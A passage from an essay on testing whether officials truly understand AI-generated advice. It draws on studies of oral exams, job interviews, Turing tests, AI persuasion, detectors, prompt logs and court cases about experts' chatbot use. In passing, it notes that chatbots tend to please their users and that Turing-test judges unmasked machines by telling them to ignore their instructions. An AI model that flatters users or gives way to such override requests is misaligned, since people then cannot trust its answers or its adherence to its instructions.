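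Questioning can also reward people who talk well. In Sarne and colleagues' examinations, students who typed more words got higher scores (correlations of 0.37 to 0.44), although their code was no better. A fuller explanation is often a better one, so the link between length and score isn't all bias. When Sarne and colleagues allowed for length, the oral score's correlation with grades on the third exercise fell from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains only part of that correlation. Longer spoken examinations were no better in New York, where the shortest one in the first term took 9 minutes and earned the highest mark, 19 out of 20, while the longest took 41 minutes and earned 12. Noting which points the official makes is safer than relying on a general impression of how she did.

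Examiners differ in strictness, and training and shared marking schemes don't fully solve this. Challen and Zilles cite research on a clinical examination for British doctors, in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. They also cite a study in which 28 people marked beginners' programs with the same scheme and hardly agreed. Council members also have political reasons to disagree. A hesitation that a supporter of the barrier hears as care will sound like ignorance to an opponent. Members could reduce these disagreements by agreeing before the meeting what a good answer would contain, then marking the answers separately.

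Rehearsal is a less serious problem, at least if the questions are hard to predict. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a student who has practised until they can answer any follow-up has learned the material. That is fair, but their AI voice examiner was predictable for a while. They told it to choose one of eight cases at random, and it chose the same one in six of the first seven examinations. A student who had heard about this could have prepared that case and little else. A council that asks about cost and timing at every meeting has the same weakness. Sarne and colleagues' examiner was harder to prepare for because it wrote its questions during the examination, based on the student's code.

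The most serious difficulty is that the council member may not recognise a wrong answer. Challen and Zilles tested their system on simulated students, including one that confidently made things up. They invented a scientific method so that the language model playing this student would have no real knowledge of it. The system gave the fabricator the lowest grade, but it had the correct answers to compare against. A council member has no such answers, and Collins's tests suggest that he may not be able to tell an expert's answers from anyone else's. If he doesn't know that a bank on the far side would raise the river, he will probably welcome the claim that it adds protection.

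He could ask a hydrologist to prepare the questions with him, on a page like Barba and Stegner's, or to mark a recording afterwards. Without one, he can at least check whether the official's answers are consistent. If she says that most of the margin covers error in the estimate, she should also say that a longer river record would allow a smaller margin. This check requires no knowledge of rivers, but it won't catch someone who is consistently wrong.

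### From students to senior officials

Job interviews are closer to the council's situation than university examinations are, and the largest recent experiment on them had encouraging results for AI interviewers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes how Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned most of a firm's 70,884 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to more job offers (12% more, according to Ipeirotis and Rizakos) and higher short-term retention of new employees.

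That shows that an AI system can conduct a useful interview, but not that either kind of interviewer could tell which applicants understood the work, since employees can stay in a job for many reasons. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that applicants may do well in a fluent conversation because of a way of talking that has nothing to do with the job.

Romaniuk surveyed 911 people in software about how job interviews had changed since 2005. The survey measures what they remember, so it can't show which interviews worked. All 911 gave identical ratings to four aspects of each period, which is another reason not to put much weight on the answers.

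The five kinds of question should work on officials as well as students, because they depend on what understanding is, which is the same for both. But the same answer can mean different things from each. A student who doesn't answer loses marks, while a senior official can say "I'd have to ask our hydrologist", and often should. An official who answers every technical question herself may be more dangerous than one who knows when to ask.

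The member can find out more by asking the official what she would ask the hydrologist and how the answer would affect her recommendation. An official who understands the advice might say, "I'd ask how far the 3.7 m drops if you leave out the biggest flood on record. If it drops a lot, the estimate depends heavily on one bad year, and I'd want to keep the whole margin." An official who only relays the advice can only offer to pass the question on. If she passes on every question, the council should invite the hydrologist to the next meeting, partly to make sure somebody in the chain understands the advice.

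Officials also have good reasons to refuse some questions. The town may be negotiating with builders, or its lawyers may have told the official not to discuss a claim. Her refusal is then much weaker evidence of poor understanding than a student's blank answer. The member can often ask about a related topic instead. If she can't discuss the bids, for example, she can still explain what would make a cheap barrier a bad one. Witnesses in court have less freedom to refuse, and "Records, disclosure and legal rules" covers how lawyers question them.

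The question about what would change her mind is especially difficult for an elected official to answer in public. If she says that gravel under the site would rule out the whole plan, her opponents may quote it for months, a risk a student doesn't face. So a vague answer to that question should count against her less than a vague answer about the margin, and the member may get a better one in a private briefing.

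Fluency should count for less with officials than with students. Most of the New York students had never taken an oral examination, while a senior official may have spent twenty years answering hostile questions. She will have learned to sound calm and to steer the conversation back to what she came to say. A smooth answer from her is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless it contains something specific that the member can check.

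Checking whether the method works would also be harder with officials. Sarne and colleagues could compare their scores with students' grades from a dozen or more courses, but most officials have no such record. A researcher could instead give officials a planted-error test, question them about other recommendations and see whether those who caught the errors also gave better answers. None of the studies of students or job applicants did this.

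Regular questioning might still be worthwhile if it changes how officials prepare. Sarne and colleagues' students agreed more strongly after the third exercise than before it that preparing for the examination had deepened their understanding of their code. This is weak evidence, because the students were reporting on themselves and only about half of those examined answered both surveys. But an official who expects the council to ask why the margin is 0.5 m has a good reason to find out beforehand, and she can use the advisory system to do it.

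## Why better AI advisers make the difference harder to see

An official who prepares for the council's questions with an advisory system may come to understand the barrier, or may just collect better answers to repeat. The council hears good answers either way. As systems improve, it will hear them from more officials who don't understand what they are saying. The argument runs like this:

1. Observers can't see understanding directly, so they infer it from good answers.
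2. A good answer is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who don't understand are less likely to give one.
3. Better advisory systems let more people who don't understand give good answers.
4. So a good answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third needs evidence, because it depends on what the systems can do and on whether people can use them while being questioned.

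### What a good answer is worth

Suppose 100 officials understand their recommendations and 100 only relay them. A council member faces one of the 200 and doesn't know which kind she is, so the odds are even. He asks a question that 90 of the officials who understand would answer well, but only 20 of those who relay would. If she answers well, she is one of 110 officials, 90 of whom understand, so the probability that she understands rises from 50% to 82%.

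Now suppose a better system lets 80 of the relayers answer well. A total of 170 people would then give good answers, so if she gives one, the probability that she understands is 53%, and the member has learned almost nothing from her answer.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the person understands than if she doesn't. Here it falls from 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The member updates his odds by multiplying them by this ratio, once for each answer if the answers are independent. Matching one of the old answers takes ln 4.5 / ln 1.125 ≈ 12.8 of the new ones, so he would need about 13 in the ten minutes he has.

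The system may also help the officials who understand, but this makes little difference because 90 of those 100 already answered well. Even if all 100 did, a good answer would raise the probability that the official understands to only 56%.

Bad answers become less informative too. In the original case, an official who answered badly had an 11% chance of understanding (10 out of 90). With the better system, that chance rises to 33% (10 out of 30), because most relayers no longer answer badly.

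These figures are invented, and the real ones will vary with the question. The danger is greatest for a member who hasn't noticed the change, because he will still feel 82% sure when he should be 53% sure.

Even the estimate of 13 answers is too optimistic, because answers are rarely independent. A relayer who has the system open for the first question will probably have it open for the last. Suppose that 80 of the 100 relayers have this help throughout and answer everything well, while the other 20 have none and answer everything badly. Suppose also that each of the 100 officials who understand has a one in ten chance of answering any given question badly. Only about 25 of them will answer all 13 questions well, compared with 80 of the relayers. A perfect run would then lower the chance that an official understands to 24%.

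That is an extreme case. Real experts' mistakes aren't random either, since someone who has answered twelve questions well will usually answer another well. But the case still shows why the member can't make up for outside help by asking more questions that the same help can answer.

### What happened to job applications

Employers have already faced something similar. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short projects with a price and a brief written proposal. They used the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which an action reveals ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Before language models became common, workers spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing a proposal.

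Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they engaged with the particular job. In the earlier period, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. After March 2024, the same improvement was worth a cut of $14.85. Employers were right to give proposals less weight. Among the workers they hired in the earlier period, a higher score predicted that the job would be finished with a five-star rating, but Galdin and Silbert found no such link in the later period.

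The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell good proposals from bad ones, but they could learn less about the worker from the difference. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for proposals in the earlier period. The workers who spent the least time on these AI-assisted proposals tended to get the highest scores.

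In a simulation where proposals revealed nothing, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumed a greater loss of information than occurred on the website.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website before and after its AI tool launched in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. For the same reason, an official who has worked out every figure herself will get less credit for a good memo than she would have in 2020.

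Employers began to rely more on workers' reputations from past jobs, which is sensible but hard on newcomers. Experienced employers discounted the letters more than inexperienced ones did. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months they studied, so employers may not have been much worse off.

AI can also easily write a proposal for someone, since readers can't interrupt a written document with questions. Whether conversation is a safer test of understanding depends on how good the AI's answers are and when it can supply them.

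### Fewer mistakes to catch

Observers have often caught relayers by spotting the AI's mistakes, such as invented sources. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, 200 decisions will contain about 20 errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they will contain about two, with a 13% chance of none.

Suppose an official who understands the advice would catch four out of five errors, and one who only relays it would catch one out of five. With 20 errors, the first would catch about 16 and the second about 4, so their records would show the difference. With only two errors, the official who understands has a 64% chance of catching both, and the relayer has a 36% chance of catching at least one, so their records may look alike. The council also has to know which two of the 200 decisions were wrong, and those errors are unlikely to be obvious. Officials who understand the subject may also check less carefully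 as mistakes become rarer.

Not all systems have reached that point, as the invented sources in South Africa's draft policy showed in 2026. But a council that relies on mistakes to reveal when someone is only relaying AI advice will find fewer mistakes after each upgrade.

### More convincing answers

People may find a system's arguments more convincing than an expert's. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and been paid to research them. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further.

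Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage mainly to the amount of information they gave. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12, and its advantage disappeared. More forceful wording doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since the AI systems used fewer intensifying words than people did.

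The listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. So a council member who feels well informed after the official's briefing should not treat that feeling as evidence that the official knows her subject.

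Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies, not judgments of whether the speaker understood those policies. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a council that votes the same evening would decide before the effect had time to fade this much.

### Preparation and live help

A system can also predict the questions. Romaniuk assembled 945 interview-preparation questions for programmers from public sources, and an applicant could have a system draft an answer to each. The applicant would still have to remember the answers, so preparation helps less than having the system available during the interview.

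The debaters' experience supports this. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of them back to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They were already some of the best debaters in the world, so an official with more to learn might gain more from the same coaching.

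Live help is a bigger problem, and delay no longer reveals it as it did in the earlier chatbot experiments, where replies took 4 to 6 seconds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems produced replies averaging 294 words in under a second. Reading that many words aloud takes about two minutes, so an official relaying the replies would have to shorten them and would lose most of the advantage that comes from volume. But the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters even when limited to their length and speed. An official relaying it might therefore sound about as good as an expert, although these conversations were typed and speaking to a room is different.

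*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) shows that live assistance is already practical, at least for the person asking the questions. It describes a program that follows the transcript of a video call and suggests what to ask next, either as keywords on request or as complete questions. Eighteen people with interviewing experience tried it in simulated interviews. They found it useful for follow-up questions, but it distracted them from the person they were interviewing. An official answering questions would have even less time to read suggestions, because they would have to reply immediately and couldn't save one for later, as an interviewer can.

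### What Turing tests add

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 of these tests, each lasting up to five minutes. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without them. Judges who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them.

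In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report that a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed the test in Finnish, though they had expected it to fail because there is much less Finnish text to learn from. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Half of the judges started by judging the language, often treating slang as a sign of a person, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Judgments based on personal experiences and tastes were somewhat more accurate.

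Knowing the person may not help much either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with both the person and the system, and 13 correctly identified the person. With only 20 rounds, that could be guesswork or a modest ability to tell them apart. The rules also banned the personal questions that friends would normally ask. Still, a colleague who thinks the official's memo "sounds like her" has weak evidence that she wrote it.

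The most accurate judges in Jones and Bergen's games were those who said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. These tactics can expose a machine that replies on its own, but a council has a harder task in this respect because an official who relays a machine's words can leave out the silly ones. A machine can also pass a Turing test without understanding floods, so the main lesson for the council is to stop listening for an artificial style.

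Ignorance was a better clue, because judges tended to be right when they chose a witness for not knowing something. This fits the earlier point that an official who admits a gap in her knowledge has told the council something useful.

### When the observer uses the same system

A council member who knows nothing about floods may ask a chatbot what to ask the official. If the official has asked the same chatbot what the council is likely to ask, the two lists of questions will overlap. Her twenty memorised answers cover few of the 242 possible changes to the barrier case, but they could cover every question he asks if the chatbot gave him the same twenty questions.

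He may then check her answer with the system, which will probably confirm it because the system produced it. If the answer is wrong, they will both believe it, and he will think he has verified it.

He could also ask the system whether her words sound like AI. Researchers are testing language models on this task. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. But even if the system answered correctly, he would learn only where the words came from.

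### Block's machine

No number of questions could remove the doubt completely. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that answers every question sensibly without any intelligence. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could, in principle, list every one of these in which one side's replies are sensible, and store the list in a machine.
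3. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types its next line.
4. The machine would therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but it would only be looking things up.
5. So the ability to give sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence. It also matters how the replies come about.

A longer test doesn't help, because the team could make a longer list for a test of any fixed length.

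Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He is answering the obvious objection that nobody could build it. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, calls the argument unsound and says that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal workings, makes it unintelligent.

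The council doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Block also gives a simpler case that is much closer to the council's own. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He looks like a genius, because the moves are excellent and nobody could tell from the moves alone that he hadn't thought of them.

Block's argument shows that no number of good answers can prove understanding, but good answers can still be strong evidence of it. An official alone in a room can't memorize Block's list. If the member asks three questions in a row, each making one of the 242 changes to the situation left by the previous question, there are 242³, or about 14 million, possible sequences. If she answers well whichever sequence he chooses, understanding is by far the most likely explanation.

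That reasoning fails if she has a live connection to a language model, because the model doesn't need a list to answer a question nobody foresaw. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end can hear the questions. An official who reads replies off a screen is like the radio. The council can protect itself against live help only by cutting the connection, since unpredictable questions protect it only against memorised answers.

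### Forces that work the other way

Officials can also learn from the same systems. If AI tutoring raised the share of officials who understand their recommendations from 50% to 80%, the odds that an official understands would be 4 to 1 before any question. A good answer, with its weak likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise those odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. That is the same probability that one good answer gave before the systems improved.

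The council would have better officials, which matters more than being able to test them. But before she answered, it would already have been 80% sure that the official understood, and her answer would have raised that to only 82%. It still couldn't identify the one in five officials who didn't understand.

It isn't clear that tutoring will have this effect. In the experiments described in the section on dependence, people who asked a chatbot for explanations generally did better afterwards than those who took its answers, but they had chosen how to use it, so the explanations may not be the cause. A busy official also has less reason to spend an evening learning if relaying advice earns the same praise as understanding it. Workers sent most of the AI-written letters that Cui and colleagues studied with little or no editing, although they were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer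 revising.

AI examiners make questioning cheaper, so a council could test every official more than once. Most of the benefit comes from being able to supervise these tests. One supervised answer with the original likelihood ratio of 4.5 provides about as much evidence as 13 unsupervised ones. Even if preparation lets 40% of relayers answer a supervised question well, the ratio is 2.25, and two independent good answers bring the probability that the member understands the advice to about 84%.

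A system could also help a member who can't recognise a wrong answer, such as the claim that the farmers' flood bank would protect the town. This helps against people who bluff, but much less against people who relay AI advice, because their answers are increasingly likely to be right.

### Which tests keep their value

Tests of an official's understanding become less useful when a better AI system can do them for her, unless the examiner controls what help she has or the evidence dates from before she had any AI help.

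| Test | As systems improve | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading her memo or hearing her speech | Loses most of its value | Knowledge of how she produced it |
| Waiting for the system's mistakes | Loses value as mistakes become rarer | Many decisions, and somebody who can find the mistakes |
| Asking predictable follow-up questions | Loses most of its value | Questions that she and her system didn't foresee |
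| Asking about changed cases in person | Keeps most of its value | No live help, and somebody who knows the right answers |
| Planting errors in the advice | Keeps its value, since the examiner decides how many errors there are | No second system to check the advice |
| Testing her without the system | Keeps its value | Supervision |
| Looking at her track record | Keeps its value for older decisions | Decisions she made before she had the system |

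The tests that still work are not equally easy to arrange. An expert has to write planted errors, and make them subtler as officials get used to catching the simple ones. Track records from before AI advice will run out, because an official appointed in 2030 may never have worked without it. Romaniuk reports that interviews with set questions and agreed marking still rank highly in hiring research as predictors of job performance. But much of that research predates AI systems that could help candidates during the interview.

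Questions about changed cases are the easiest to keep. The council could let the official use her laptop for most of the meeting, as she would at work, then ask her to close it for the last five minutes while a member asks two or three questions prepared by a hydrologist. If she attends by video and nobody can supervise her, the council should treat her answers as the joint work of her and any AI system she may be using. Those answers can still help the council decide about the barrier, but it should wait to judge her understanding until she can come in person.

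## Records, disclosure and legal rules

Closing the laptop stops the official from consulting an AI system during the meeting, but she may already have prepared with its help. The council could ask to see what she typed, how her memo changed between drafts, or what she declared about using AI. These records usually show whether she used AI, but they are evidence of her understanding of the barrier only if they include some of her own thinking.

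### Prompt logs

A prompt log is the saved history of what a user typed into an AI system and what the system replied. Suppose the water official's log shows that she asked for a recommended height, the reasons for it and the questions the council is likely to ask. The council can tell from the log that she used the system, but not whether she spent the rest of the evening thinking about the reasons.

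A different log could be much more informative. Suppose the decision-maker tells the system that the river gauge was in another place before 1990 and asks how that affects the 3.7 m estimate. The system replies that the effect is small. She objects that the biggest flood on record came before 1990, and asks for the estimate with and without it. This exchange is good evidence of understanding, because she raised a relevant problem before the system did and challenged a poor answer.

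An official who objects to an AI's advice in a logged chat might still have got the objection from a hydrologist or another chatbot, so the council should ask her about it in person. If officials learn that councils read the logs, some will have one AI system write clever objections to put to another. A log with no objections is weaker evidence about whether she understands the advice, because the advice may have been right or she may have corrected it on paper.

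Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, may have been the first minister whose chatbot log became public. *New Scientist* requested it under freedom-of-information law and believed this was the first such test in the world, according to Willison's *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025). The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that ministers' search histories had stayed private because a search doesn't produce new information.

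In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld the full ChatGPT history of Kyle, its secretary of state (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). It objected that the history mixed personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). A narrower request, for what he had typed as secretary of state, succeeded in March (*FOI2025-00120*, 2025).

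City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what words such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. Asking what "quantum" means shows at most what he didn't know before he read the answer. People who asked chatbots for explanations also tended to learn more than people who asked for finished work. The prompt about small businesses would look the same whether Kyle repeated the reply as his own view or compared it with what business owners had told him.

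In 2026 Tech.eu reported that neither Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, nor Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has urged members of parliament to stop writing speeches with ChatGPT. The lack of official chatbot use doesn't show that they understand their work better than Kyle did. A government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct, so either minister could read out a paragraph that a chatbot wrote for a civil servant, and no log in the minister's name would record it.

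In August 2026, Irish government departments made a broader denial, saying they did not use AI to answer questions from journalists or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers. Lawyers quoted by the Law Society of Ireland think Irish freedom-of-information law could cover officials' use of chatbots, so a journalist could check the denial by requesting logs.

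### Draft histories and declarations

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document. If 600 words appear in an official's memo within a second, she probably pasted them, though possibly from her own notes. Slow typing doesn't prove that she composed the text herself, because she could be retyping a chatbot's answer.

Changes between drafts are more useful than typing speed for judging whether a decision-maker understands the advice. Suppose her first draft says that the 0.5 m margin allows for waves and error, and her second adds that the site is sheltered, so most of the margin is for error. A council member can ask what led her to add that.

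Disclosure statements depend on honesty, and officials have a reason to hide their use of AI. In a 2025 paper reporting 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. A form that records only whether the official used AI also fails to distinguish an engineer who corrected the system's mistakes from a councillor who read its answer aloud. The council would do better to ask which parts the system drafted, what the official checked them against and what she changed.

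### Detection software

Detection software estimates whether AI wrote a text. Some programs learn from large collections of human and AI writing, and others measure how easily a language model can predict each word. Measuring predictability can mistake human writing for AI writing, because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

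The best detectors are now much more accurate. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one. The most accurate, Pangram, was the only one that could wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human-written texts without missing many more AI-written ones.

Even a 0.5% false-positive rate can make a wrong flag likely if the council checks everything the official writes. If she produces 200 documents a year without AI and the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rate can also be higher for some kinds of writer, even when the average is low. The council should therefore ask the official about a flagged document rather than treat the flag as proof that she used AI.

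Watermarks may provide stronger evidence. A developer can make its language model slightly favour certain words, creating a pattern that the developer's software can later recognise. Google does this with text from its Gemini app, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would do so too, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The software estimates the probability that a particular model wrote the text. Heavy rewriting can weaken the pattern.

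People without such software sometimes treat punctuation as a sign of AI use. In a recent American case, Apple argued that an opposing expert's increasing use of em dashes showed that she had used AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that the court called this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive".

### Cross-examining an expert

Courts have long tested whether experts can defend their opinions. In an American civil case, the expert usually writes a report explaining her opinions and the reasons for them. The other side's lawyer can then question her under oath, often in a deposition before the trial and again in court. The lawyer has usually studied the report with another expert's help, but the witness must answer without help.

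Suppose a flooded homeowner sues the town, and the town's expert says that 4.2 m was a reasonable height. After preparing with a specialist, the homeowner's lawyer could ask which river records the expert used, whether she left out any years, and how the estimate would change if she included them. A witness who only relays an AI-written report would find such questions about changed cases hard to answer.

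A lawyer cross-examining a decision-maker is trying to win the case, not to measure what she understands. Lawyers often ask yes-or-no questions, which give a knowledgeable witness little room to explain, and they may avoid a question they expect her to answer well. Her own side will have rehearsed her. She may also testify by video, where the court can't easily see what is on her screen.

*Matter of Weber*, a New York case from 2024, shows what good questioning can reveal. Owen Weber claimed that his aunt, who managed a trust for him, should have sold its house in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated how much the trust would have gained if she had sold it in 2004 and invested the money. Schopf (2024), in *Matter of Weber*, the judge's decision, lists what went wrong:

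- Ranson didn't know the difference between two ways of calculating damages, lost capital and lost profit.
- He started his calculation in 2004, although the trust didn't own the house until 2008. He had watched the whole hearing by video, including the evidence about 2008, but kept to his date.
- He skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard, saying that it cost too much.

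The judge rejected Ranson's figures for reasons like these before he discussed AI. Ranson had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculations, but he couldn't remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The judge then asked Copilot the same question about the investment on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,200 to a little over $951,000.

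That variation makes Copilot a poor calculator, but it is only about 0.3%. Ranson himself misestimated the cost of selling the house by about $18,000. His inability to explain Copilot is also weaker evidence than his confusion about damages, because many people who understand their calculations couldn't explain how a spreadsheet program works. But an expert should be able to tell the court what he asked the program to calculate.

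Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that courts should hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Other courts don't have to follow this decision. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, argues that a special rule for AI was unnecessary because experts already have to show their work. An expert who uses a chatbot should hand over the prompts, just as one who uses a spreadsheet should hand over the spreadsheet. This seems right for testing understanding, because what matters is whether the expert can defend the method, whatever tool he used.

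### When the expert's prompts come out

In 2026, lawyers in a case about an explosion that killed three people in Houston obtained an expert's ChatGPT prompts. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) takes its title from one of them. The manufacturer 3M had hired the expert, an engineer named Autenrieth, to give an opinion on its safety checks. The day before his deposition, the victims' lawyers found a five-page list of sources among 14,000 pages of documents, and the list suggested AI use. He then produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck.

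The victims' lawyers claimed ChatGPT had written most of the report. Autenrieth's lawyer told CBS News (*Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*) that Autenrieth used it for formatting, structure and drafting only after reviewing the documents, and did not let it form his opinions. 3M also said he had reached his own conclusions first.

The prompt that asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault" is better evidence of bias than of ignorance. An engineer could have typed it after studying the explosion carefully and deciding that 3M was blameless, or without reading anything. Dated notes from before the first prompt would help show which happened, particularly if they gave the engineer's reasons. Chatbots tend to please their users, so the reply to such a prompt is also weak evidence that 3M was blameless. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M, but the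 verdict doesn't show how much the prompts mattered.

Autenrieth produced his log without a court order. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a judge ordered an expert to hand over her prompts because she had used AI to choose which documents to work with, which made the prompts part of her method. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that the order is on hold while a more senior judge reviews it. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed a rule requiring parties to disclose AI systems and prompts, with a separate process for AI output in expert reports, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

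### A real expert with invented sources

A court can also reject an expert who probably understands the subject. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general was defending a state law against election deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images. He submitted a written statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft the statement, which cited two articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

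In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's statement and refused to let him correct it. He had signed it under penalty of perjury without checking the references, though he normally used software to check them in his academic articles. The judge said that this "shatters his credibility with this Court." The court didn't dispute his qualifications or object to his use of AI for research, and it accepted that the mistake was innocent.

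The decision makes sense as a way to protect courts from false evidence. CBS News cites a database of more than 1,300 known American cases since 2023 in which AI invented material in legal proceedings. But the decision shows very little about what Hancock knew. He said he stood by every claim in the statement, including those with invented sources, and cross-examination could have tested whether he could support them. Someone who understood nothing about deepfakes could have avoided the same outcome by looking up the references.

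The US District Court for the District of Minnesota suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and, if so, how they checked the result. In October 2026 a federal committee considered whether to require lawyers to include a certification about AI in their court filings. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee's meeting papers recommended against this because existing rules already gave courts enough power.

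### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who relies on AI can at least answer questions about it. A party might instead offer AI output without an expert, for example by calling a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is meant for this situation. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) contains the latest published draft. The rule would apply when AI output takes the place of expert testimony, and would set the same requirements that Rule 702 sets for human experts, including enough data and a reliable method applied properly to the case.

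Under the revised draft, the party would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests of the system's accuracy. The committee remains worried that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. A chatbot can answer questions, but it isn't under oath and has no reputation or career to lose.

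The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Some people thought it was premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Trial lawyers objected that it could cover ordinary evidence such as location data and security footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

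In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts reports that invited specialists at a meeting on 15 October struggled to say how "AI-generated" evidence differs from the ordinary use of software. By November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

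Rule 702 already applies to an expert who signs and presents an AI-written report as her own opinion. Rule 707 won't apply to her, even if courts adopt it. It is up to the opposing lawyer to find out how much of the report she can defend.

### Officials and the Morgan cases

Officials rarely face questioning in American courts about how they reached their decisions. The main precedents come from a dispute in the 1930s about fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders said the secretary of agriculture had set their maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The secretary could let staff collect and summarise the evidence, but had to consider it himself before deciding.

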